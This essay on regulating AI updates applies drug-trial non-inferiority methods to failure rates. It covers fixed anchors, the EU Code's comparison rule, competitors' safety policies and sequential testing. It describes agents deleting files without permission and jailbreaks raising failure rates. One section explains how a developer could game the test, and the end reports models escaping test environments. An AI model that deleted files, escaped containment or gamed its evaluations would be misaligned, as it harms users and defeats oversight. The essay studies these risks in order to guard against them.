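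The low percentages are not very reassuring for AI, because the simulated chains had two protections that a comparison with the previous release lacks. Everson-Stewart and Emerson tied the required effect to an estimate, carried forward from the first trial, of how well each drug would do against a placebo. A new drug replaced the reference only if it appeared better, whereas a new AI release usually becomes the reference simply because it is the newest.

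AI developers also build many releases by modifying the previous one, so a defect can carry over. In the simulation closest to this case, each new drug came from a group that was, on average, slightly worse than the current standard. In one such setting, an ineffective drug won approval in 23% of chains, even with the right analysis. This happened in no chains when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed.

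The estimate of the first drug's ratio mattered too. In a setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined closely, the true ratio was at most 1.5. The chains that later approved an ineffective drug had typically estimated it as about 1.9, while the other chains had typically estimated it as 1.7. The first ineffective drug typically appeared around the ninth trial, so a regulator who reviewed only the first few trials would probably have seen nothing wrong.

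Evidence from real trials is less reassuring than the simulations. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected trials registered between 2000 and 2007 to estimate the treatments' true effects. A later observational study concluded, as its title states, that *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*. According to the study, researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. A weak margin makes drift possible, but that does not show that any particular line of drugs got worse.

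Poorly run trials increase the risk of drift. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If that treatment becomes the standard, the next trial compares against a worse reference. An AI test that makes configurations look more alike than they are would create the same risk at every release.

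### A fixed anchor or a cumulative limit

The simplest protection is a *fixed anchor*, an accepted release against which every later candidate has to meet the margin. If the anchor fails in 2 of every 10,000 runs and the margin is 1.5, the tenth release has to fail in fewer than 3, just like the first. The laboratory should run the anchor again alongside each candidate so that both are tested on the same tasks with the same grader. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* takes a similar approach to finding the shortest effective course of treatment. It tests all the lengths in one trial, because researchers who shorten the course step by step, each time comparing it with the last accepted length, can gradually lose the benefit.

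A *cumulative limit* caps the total worsening since the anchor while letting the laboratory compare each release with the previous one. The laboratory multiplies the successive ratios to get the total, but their errors accumulate. If each comparison uses new runs with about 128 failures per configuration, the product of ten ratios could be wrong by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. A direct comparison between the tenth release and the anchor could be wrong by a factor of 1.28.

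Dividing the cumulative limit among releases in advance would be worse, because smaller margins take far more runs to test. If ten releases share a total increase of a factor of 1.5, each gets a margin of about 1.04. Testing that margin takes about 64 million runs of each configuration, compared with 640,000 for a margin of 1.5. A regulator who wants a cumulative limit should therefore test each release directly against the anchor. The limit can be looser than the margin for a single release, such as 2 instead of 1.5, to leave room for several worthwhile changes.

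The anchor can also move when safety improves. A regulator could adopt a release as the new anchor if the upper confidence bound on its ratio to the current anchor is below 1, and otherwise keep the current one. This protects improvements, but a developer who shows that a release is safer faces a stricter limit next time, so some developers might avoid looking for that evidence.

### When an old anchor stops being informative

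A fixed anchor eventually has little in common with the systems compared against it. If the original agent could only edit files and the new one can also browse the web and make payments, the comparison covers only file editing. Giving the old model the new tools would create a configuration that the regulator never accepted. The laboratory may also be unable to run the old release because the developer has deleted the model or another company has shut down a service the release needs.

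The anchor can also become less safe without changing. Suppose attackers discover a jailbreak that raises its failure rate from 2 to 10 in 10,000. A margin of 1.5 against the anchor would now allow a candidate to fail in almost 15 of every 10,000 runs, even though the regulator accepted the anchor when it failed in 2. This is the AI version of a failure of constancy. The regulator can guard against it by also keeping the original limit of 3 in 10,000 as a ceiling. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins for migraine drugs at least partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials.

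At some point, the regulator has to fully reassess whether the current system's risk is acceptable in its own right. This covers new tools and new kinds of harm and can provide a new anchor, but it costs much more than a ratio test and relies more on judgement. If the regulator approves whatever is already in use because people have come to depend on it, the reassessment becomes another form of drift. A sensible safeguard is to make the regulator publish the total increase in risk since the first anchor, as far as it can still be measured, before choosing a new one.

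The three methods work best together. A test against the previous release measures the effect of an update, a test against the anchor limits how much worse the system can get across releases, and a full reassessment replaces the anchor when it no longer resembles the systems in use.

### The EU's comparison rule

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already has a rule for comparing a new model with an accepted one, in Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers the most advanced models, and companies compare them separately for each *systemic risk*, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

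A model can be a *safe reference model* for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The company has enough insight into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

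The first condition lets older models qualify without the full assessment. That was convenient when the Code began, but it means some references are considered to have an acceptable level of risk only because nobody has reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to suspect such an increase.

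The chapter gives no number for "negligible", and the phrase is difficult to apply. Suppose two equally capable models each answer half of 400 questions correctly on average. Their scores will often differ by several percentage points by chance, with a 95% range of about 7 points either way. With ten independent benchmarks and no tolerance for chance, a model identical to the reference would almost always fail the condition by scoring higher on at least one. But with a tolerance of 7 points on every benchmark, a real increase in capability could go undetected. To have a 90% chance of showing that an equally capable model is less than 1 point above the reference, a company would need about 52,500 questions. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number, though probably not to the size of a light-weight benchmark.

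Samwald and colleagues also require companies to allow for measurement errors and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Unlike the margins discussed so far, which loosen the comparison, this one makes it stricter when the evidence is uncertain. One way to apply it would be to require the upper confidence bound for the difference in scores to be below a stated limit. The chapter gives no number for this margin either.

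### Capabilities and failure rates

Requiring equal or lower scores makes sense if a higher score means more danger, as on a test of weapons knowledge. The chapter also allows "minor increases in capabilities", which suggests that its benchmarks mostly measure capabilities. But a model can match its reference on such tests and still fail more often. For example, if a developer loosens the filter that stops an agent from deleting files, the agent's failure rate may triple while its capability scores stay the same.

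The condition about known differences covers some of these cases, since a company knows when it has loosened a filter. But it does not explicitly require the company to measure how much failure rates change as a result. A ratio-based threshold could add that requirement for behaviour, especially behaviour related to loss of control. Capability benchmarks would still be used to test for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

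*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the rule using Anthropic's models. If the company can show that its large model, Opus, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet, then Sonnet may qualify by comparison. This is reasonable for dangers that depend on capability, but less reliable for failure rates, because a less capable model may follow its safety instructions less consistently. In the SimpleAudit tests, for example, the smaller version of Google's Gemma 3 had a lower safety score than the larger one.

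### What a qualifying model avoids

The comparison rule reduces outside scrutiny more than it relaxes the safety standard. The company still has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, report to the AI Office and justify its use of the comparison. But a qualifying model is exempt from these duties:

| Duty | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Independent outside experts evaluate the model | Applies to each risk for which the model qualifies |
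| Outside evaluators get free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards | Applies to each risk for which the model qualifies |
| The company updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months | Applies only if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| The company publishes a summary of its report on the model, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Applies if the model qualifies |

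A company whose models all qualify also does not have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework.

The exemptions save work on models that probably add little risk. But the company initially judges that it does not need outside evaluators, who are the most likely to notice if its comparison is wrong.

If the reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet all the duties it had avoided. The chapter does not automatically require the company to withdraw the newer model during that time. But a separate rule requires the company to act if it finds the newer model's own risks unacceptable, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary.

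Official publications from 2026 do not supply the missing numbers. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still offers the version of 10 July 2025. In October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets a different part of the chapter, on who within a company should manage risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs had recommended regular updates, such as every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office. The gap has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers to enforce the law took effect. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

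### Whether the Code prevents chains

If model B qualifies by comparison with model A, drift is possible only if B can then serve as the reference for model C. The Code requires a reference released after July 2025 to have gone through the full risk assessment. If B's developer skipped the outside evaluation because B was similar to A, B's assessment was arguably incomplete, and C has to be compared with A or another fully assessed model. On this reading, the Code prevents long chains of comparisons, as a fixed anchor would.

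A company could reply that B did complete the process, because the Code says that a similar model does not need an outside evaluation. On that reading, B can be the reference for C, and C for D. One provision fits the strict reading better. When a reference loses its status, the company has to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the newer model's full assessment, which implies that the assessment was not full before. The Code also says to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But Samwald and colleagues do not address chains directly.

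Even the looser reading gives some protection, because the company has to find each model's risks acceptable in their own right. But it sets no cumulative limit. Each model can be slightly more capable than its reference as long as the increase in risk is not "material", and after ten such increases the total can be material. The exemption from six-monthly updates also removes a regular check from the models most likely to be part of a chain. The AI Office could solve most of this problem by stating that a model that relied on the comparison cannot become a reference until it has had the full assessment, including the outside evaluation.

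### When a competitor is less careful

Some companies' policies use a reference that they do not control at all. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025 and found six that explicitly or implicitly consider risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | How other developers' models affect its policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
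| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards in a similar case if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | It may lower security for a model that is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | It treats a risk as critical only if the harm would not occur without its particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
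| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The case for this approach is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. They also take money and time, and can put a careful company at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI attach conditions. Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that another developer's model was dangerous and lacked comparable safeguards. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

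The argument works only if a company can establish that a competitor's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not raise total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues note that companies find it hard to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider can easily underestimate them.

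Even with perfect information, total risk can rise. A criminal may not know that the more dangerous model exists, may find it harder to use, or may combine two models with different strengths. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the number of failures depends on how many people use each system. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests and fails in 2 of every million, while its competitor fails in 6. If the first company lets its rate rise to 6, it causes 400 extra failures, and the competitor's users are no safer. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

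The larger danger is that companies lower their safety standards in response to each other. If two companies take turns accepting a failure rate 1.2 times the other's, the rate after ten turns is 6.2 times the original, the same as after ten successive releases. OpenAI's condition would prevent this spiral if every company adopted it and measured accurately, because no company could become less safe than its least safe competitor. But the others could become almost as unsafe. If one company's system failed in 20 of every 10,000 runs, two competitors with 2 and 3 failures per 10,000 could both rise to 19.

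Williams, Dreksler and colleagues call this sudden decline a "race to the bottom". They call a slower one a "boiling frog", in which each company makes a small change that seems justified on its own. They add that this reasoning may not protect a company in court. If a worker develops a disease after exposure at several asbestos mines, some courts hold every mine liable, even though exposure at the others would have been enough to cause the disease.

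The EU Code accepts a comparison with other developers' models in one area. It exempts a model from its rules against theft and unauthorised access if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The argument is weaker if the stolen model is less capable overall but better at something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. For safeguards against harmful behaviour, the Code requires insight into the reference model, which would usually rule out a competitor's closed model, though Williams, Dreksler and colleagues consider the EU's position on such comparisons unclear.

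## A complete rule, worked through with numbers

A regulator who has chosen a margin, a reference and a way to check the test can combine them into a single rule. The rule below is for the running example, an AI agent that sometimes deletes files without permission, and another system would need different numbers. The reference is a fixed anchor that fails in 2 of every 10,000 test runs.

| Part of the rule | In this illustration | What goes wrong without it |
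|---|---|---|
| Ratio margin | The upper confidence bound for the ratio of the candidate's failure rate to the anchor's is below 1.5 | An update can more than double the failure rate and still stay under the ceiling |
| Absolute ceiling | The upper confidence bound for the candidate's own failure rate is below 5 in 10,000 | If the anchor turns out to be unsafe, an equally unsafe candidate passes |
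| Minimum number of failures | The anchor fails at least 100 times | A pass can depend on five or six logs, so one grading mistake can reverse it |
| Positive control | A version known to fail twice as often as the anchor gets an interval that includes 2 and excludes 1 | A test that makes all configurations look alike passes dangerous candidates |
| Fixed anchor | The laboratory compares every candidate with the first release the regulator accepted | Small increases add up over many releases |
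| Registered plan | The developer files the tasks, the definition of failure, the number of runs and the analysis before testing | The developer can pick whichever definition or analysis gives a pass |

The laboratory runs the anchor and the candidate 640,000 times each and needs about 71,000 more runs for the control. At 10 cents a run, the whole test costs about $135,000.

When the anchor fails in 2 of every 10,000 runs, the margin is stricter than the ceiling. The ceiling matters only if the anchor's measured rate rises above about 3.3 in 10,000, because 1.5 times that rate is 5. A cautious regulator could set the ceiling at 3 in 10,000 instead. The number of deletions a ceiling allows in real use depends on how much more dangerous the test tasks are than ordinary work. For an agent that completes 600 million runs a year, a ceiling of 5 in 10,000 allows 3,000 deletions a year if the test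 tasks are a hundred times as dangerous, and 10,000 if they are thirty times as dangerous.

The plan has to define failure precisely enough that two people would count the same runs as failures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's controls. A laboratory could start from that description but would still have to specify what "significant" means, for example by listing the folders that the agent must not touch.

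### Three invented results

Suppose the anchor fails 128 times and the candidate 120 times. The ratio is 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.20, and the upper bound for the candidate's failure rate is about 2.2 in 10,000. If the control also meets its conditions, the candidate clearly passes.

Suppose that attackers have discovered a new jailbreak, and the laboratory has added it to the tasks for both configurations. The anchor fails 512 times and the candidate 544 times. The ratio is 1.06 and its upper bound is 1.20, so the candidate meets the margin. But the candidate fails in 8.5 of every 10,000 runs, above the ceiling of 5, so the regulator refuses it. The anchor is also over the ceiling and still in use. Refusing the candidate doesn't change that, so the regulator also has to require a fix for the anchor.

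In the remaining case, neither configuration fails during the test. For unauthorised deletions, this would almost certainly mean the test was broken, since the anchor should fail about 128 times. A working test could more plausibly record no failures of a rarer kind, such as emailing a customer's file to a stranger. The ratio is then undefined, but the regulator can still use an absolute limit.

If the candidate's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is:

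(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound for the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 640,000 runs, the bound is 0.47 in 100,000. The other tests in the rule allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass instead of 5%. Using 2.5% here replaces 3 with 3.7 and raises the bound to 0.58 in 100,000. If the regulator sets a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for this failure, the candidate passes on either calculation.

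The plan needs to state beforehand that the result will depend on the ceiling if there are too few failures to use a ratio. It also needs a control that does email files to strangers, because otherwise the zeros may only mean that the grader can't recognise this failure.

This pass is weaker than an ordinary one because a test of this size could miss a large ratio. If the candidate failed in 4 of every million runs and the anchor in 1 of every 10 million, the ratio would be 40, but both would probably show few or no failures in the test. The regulator has to decide whether the ceiling is low enough that missing such a ratio doesn't matter. If the factor of a hundred holds for this failure too, the upper bound allows about 35 misdirected files a year.

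### After an inconclusive result

Even a candidate as safe as the anchor has about a 10% chance of missing the margin. A developer with ten such releases a year should therefore expect about one inconclusive result annually, and the regulator needs a policy for handling them.

In the earlier result, the anchor fails 128 times and the candidate 160 times, which gives a ratio of 1.25 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.58. In the harm calculation that produced the margin of 1.5, the regulator would tolerate at most 30 more permanently lost files a year. A ratio of 1.25 implies 15 more a year, and a ratio of 1.58 implies 35.

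The developer could run more tests. If the observed ratio stayed at 1.25, the upper bound would fall below 1.5 after about 1.04 million runs of each configuration. But the observed ratio will vary from test to test, so if the true ratio is 1.25, a new test would need about 2.8 million runs of each configuration to have a 90% chance of passing. Fixing the agent may be cheaper.

The regulator could instead allow a limited release. If the candidate handles a tenth of the service's traffic for three months, it completes 15 million runs. The anchor would fail about 30 times in that many runs, and a candidate with a ratio of 1.58 would fail about 47 times. The 17 extra deletions would include about one permanent loss, compared with about nine if the candidate handled all the traffic. The regulator could reduce the harm further by limiting the release to customers with backups. About 30 failures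 are too few to determine the ratio, so the laboratory would have to continue testing, and the permission should expire automatically if the laboratory doesn't provide the evidence.

Refusing release is the right default when a failure is irreversible or harms people who never chose to use the agent, and also when the developer ran too few tests. If every inconclusive result led to a limited release, a developer with a doubtful candidate would do better to run a small test than a large one. Limited release should therefore be available only to candidates that have met every other condition, including the minimum number of failures and the positive control.

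### A staged version

A regulator could also plan two stages from the beginning, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs. The developer would have to rule out a ratio of 1.8 or higher before release, and a ratio of 1.3 or higher after release.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to exclude | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Total failures needed | 122 | 611 |
| Runs of each configuration | 305,000 | 1.53 million |
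| Cost for both at 10 cents a run | $61,000 | $306,000 |
| Cost for both at $5 a run | $3.1 million | $15.3 million |

The second column includes the runs from before release, so the developer would need about 1.22 million more runs of each configuration. Before release, the anchor would fail only about 61 times, so the minimum of 100 anchor failures would have to be lower at that stage, perhaps 40.

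The first stage is a weak filter, because a candidate that fails 1.5 times as often as the anchor would pass it about 20% of the time. The regulator could limit the candidate's use until the second stage is complete, and set a date for withdrawing the candidate if it hasn't passed that stage by then.

The argument for two stages is weaker when runs are cheap. At 10 cents a run, a large developer could pay for both stages before release, and a regulator should usually insist that it do so. The argument is stronger if each run costs $5.

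Another reason for a second stage is that even a realistic simulation can produce a different ratio from the one in real use, as OpenAI's did for harassment. To measure the real ratio directly, the developer could randomly assign customers to the anchor or the candidate. At 2 failures per million ordinary runs, collecting 611 failures would take about 305 million runs, or six months of the whole service's traffic. The developer would also have to detect the failures, each of which would delete a customer's file.

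An AI regulator should be careful about copying the FDA's shortcut for companies that excluded a ratio of 1.3 before approval. If a laboratory applied the usual 95% interval at both stages, a candidate with a true ratio of exactly 1.3 would get two chances to pass, which would raise its probability of a false pass from 2.5% to about 4.6%.

### Checking the results before the test ends

The false-pass rate grows with every extra check, because the observed ratio moves up and down by chance and the laboratory can stop when it is low. Suppose a candidate is exactly at the margin, and the laboratory calculates a new 95% interval at five equally spaced points, stopping as soon as the candidate passes. The chance of a false pass is then about 7%. With ten checks it is almost 10%, and with unlimited checks and runs the candidate would eventually pass.

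Medical researchers commonly solve this by fixing the number of checks beforehand and requiring stronger evidence at the early ones. With the O'Brien–Fleming method, a laboratory that plans five checks replaces the usual 1.96 in the confidence interval with 2.04 × √(5 ÷ *k*) at check *k*. The table applies this to a margin of 1.5.

| Total failures so far | Multiplier | Highest observed ratio that passes |
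|---|---|---|
| 51 | 4.56 | 0.35 |
| 102 | 3.23 | 0.79 |
| 154 | 2.63 | 0.98 |
| 205 | 2.28 | 1.09 |
| 256 | 2.04 | 1.16 |

A single test at 256 failures would pass a ratio of up to about 1.17, so the four early checks tighten the final limit only slightly. A laboratory can also reject a candidate early without any correction, because rejecting can't cause a false pass.

Vaccine surveillance needs more frequent checks. Each week, researchers in the United States have compared the number of problems such as seizures after a new vaccine with the expected number. They calculate how much better the data fit a raised risk than an unchanged one, and compare the result with a threshold high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole surveillance period at 5%. Repeating an ordinary significance test every week would produce many false alarms over a year or two.

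This method fits the monitoring of an AI system after release, where the purpose is to notice extra failures. Before release, the regulator wants to limit false passes instead, so the starting assumption has to be that the candidate is too dangerous. A simple test of this kind works like a series of bets:

1. The laboratory runs the anchor and the candidate equally often and starts with a score of 1.
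2. Each time the anchor fails, it multiplies the score by 1.25.
3. Each time the candidate fails, it multiplies the score by 5/6.
4. The candidate passes if the score reaches 40.

If the candidate is exactly at the margin of 1.5, it accounts for 60% of the failures. The average multiplier is then 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Such a score has at most a 1 in 40 chance (the familiar 2.5%) of ever reaching 40, even if the laboratory checks it after every failure. Statisticians call a test with this property *anytime valid*.

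For a candidate as safe as the anchor, the score reaches 40 after about 185 failures on average, fewer than the 256 in the fixed test, although some tests would take far longer. For a slightly worse candidate, with a true ratio of 1.3, the score would reach 40 only about a third of the time, however long the test continued, even though that ratio is within the margin. Smaller bets would raise that chance but slow the test for safer candidates. The registered plan therefore has to state the multipliers and a maximum number of runs.

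Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI updates. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed the same within a tolerance. The test is anytime valid and uses an AI judge to choose which prompts people should label. That could save a lot of human work, but the test measures accuracy, and ordinary mistakes are usually far more common than 2 in 10,000.

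### How a developer could game the rule

The developer has a financial interest in passing and usually knows the system better than the regulator does, so it could exploit that knowledge to make the anchor look worse. Suppose the candidate really fails 1.8 times as often as the anchor, with about 230 failures against 128. If the developer runs the anchor with a badly written system prompt and the anchor's failure count rises to 200, the ratio falls to 1.15 and the upper bound to 1.39, so the candidate passes. An independent laboratory should keep a copy of the anchor, with its original prompt and tools, and run it itself. If the anchor's true failure rate is still 2 in 10,000, its count will fall outside 100 to 160 less than 1% of the time. The regulator should investigate any count outside that range before accepting the ratio.

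Choosing easy tasks is harder to detect. Suppose the developer has loosened the deletion filter for shared folders but supplies tasks that use only private ones. Both configurations produce plenty of failures, and the ratio is close to 1. Even the positive control can look normal if its extra failures happen in private folders. The laboratory should therefore choose the tasks itself, starting from a list of what has changed, and keep them secret until the test. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, already has a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that gives models secret "blind data" not meant for training. The programme is starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet test agents for unsafe behaviour.

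Adding harmless runs, in which nothing could go wrong, lowers the measured failure rate. In the jailbreak example, the candidate failed 544 times in 640,000 runs, which exceeded the ceiling. Adding a million harmless runs would lower its rate from 8.5 to 3.3 in 10,000, below the ceiling. The ratio would still be 1.06 if the anchor got the same extra runs. A developer could also lower the ratio by adding harmless runs only to the candidate's total. A candidate with 256 failures in 640,000 runs fails twice as often as an anchor with 128 failures in the same number, but another 640,000 harmless runs for the candidate would make the two rates equal. To prevent both kinds of padding, the plan should list every task and its number of runs, use the same numbers for both configurations, and exclude all other runs.

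Finally, a developer can keep retesting until a candidate passes. A candidate exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing each independent test, so after 28 tests it has about an even chance of having passed at least one. Requiring the developer to register every test before it starts, and to report abandoned ones, reveals repeated testing but doesn't settle how to treat an honest second attempt. A simple solution is to allow a false-pass rate of 1.25% on the first test and halve it for each later test. The total chance of a false pass then can never exceed 2.5%, but each attempt needs stronger evidence than the last.

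The limit has to cover minor variants too, or a developer could change one word of the system prompt and begin again. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a similar problem for AI systems that do statistical analyses and keep receiving updates. Its procedure controls the total risk of error over a system's lifetime, however many updates anyone proposes and however they choose them. A procedure could achieve this by never approving anything, but the paper shows that its own reliably approves updates whose error rates are far enough below the limit. These errors are false statistical findings, so a regulator would need to adapt the method to unsafe behaviour.

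### Who could run the tests now

Organisations that could run such tests exist or are being set up in the United States, but the main official announcements give no numerical relative margin. NIST's announcement of its testing guidance and California's announcement of its November 2026 recommendations don't include one, and neither does the Carnegie Endowment's summary of its report on California's AI law. The EU's Code of Practice also lacks one.

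NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft gives technical staff voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, which could help a laboratory write its registered plan. In a later report, AI 800-3, NIST used 22 language models and three benchmarks to test a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each AI model's accuracy. A laboratory with a limited set of tasks can use this method to measure uncertainty more efficiently. However, the method concerns accuracy, so a laboratory would have to check that it works when almost every run is safe.

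NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also begun to cover comparisons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft that the centre published for comment in November 2026. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift usually means how much a system adds to what people can do without it. Measuring uplift is useful for judging whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but it is different from comparing two releases of the same agent.

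California is closer to having testers with legal standing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in September 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a public registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for these organisations. It also calls for advice on requiring large developers to have verifiers on site. A verifier with that access could keep the anchor, choose the tasks and see every abandoned test.

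The resulting recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would go further by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Most would need new legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January.

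The recommendations also include a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a governance blog, neither this proposal nor a similar one in Congress appears to define what evidence would trigger a shutdown. A ratio would be a poor trigger because one catastrophic failure may be reason enough to act but is far too little data for a ratio. A ratio is better suited to deciding whether an ordinary update can go ahead.

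The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a different division of work in the state's existing law, SB 53. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Under that approach, a developer would probably propose its own margin and a verifier would check whether the candidate met it. Under the new recommendations, the state could set the margin itself. That is safer for a ratio rule, because a developer could propose a margin of 3, and even an accurate test against that margin would give little protection. But Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, and nobody yet has enough experience with such tests to know which margins developers can meet. The state could begin by requiring developers to publish their ratios and intervals, then set a margin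 after a year or two of results.

Money and containment may limit testing sooner than the law does. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. OpenAI supplied the credits. At 10 cents a run, the test in the illustration would cost about a third as much, so its cost isn't unrealistic. But a verifier that depends on a developer's credits may hesitate to ask for another million runs. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting a fee from developers and paying the verifier directly.

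Each run also gives an agent a chance to act outside the test. Newsom's announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A laboratory that plans more than a million runs, some with the safeguards removed, should test its containment first and stop the whole experiment if an agent gets out.
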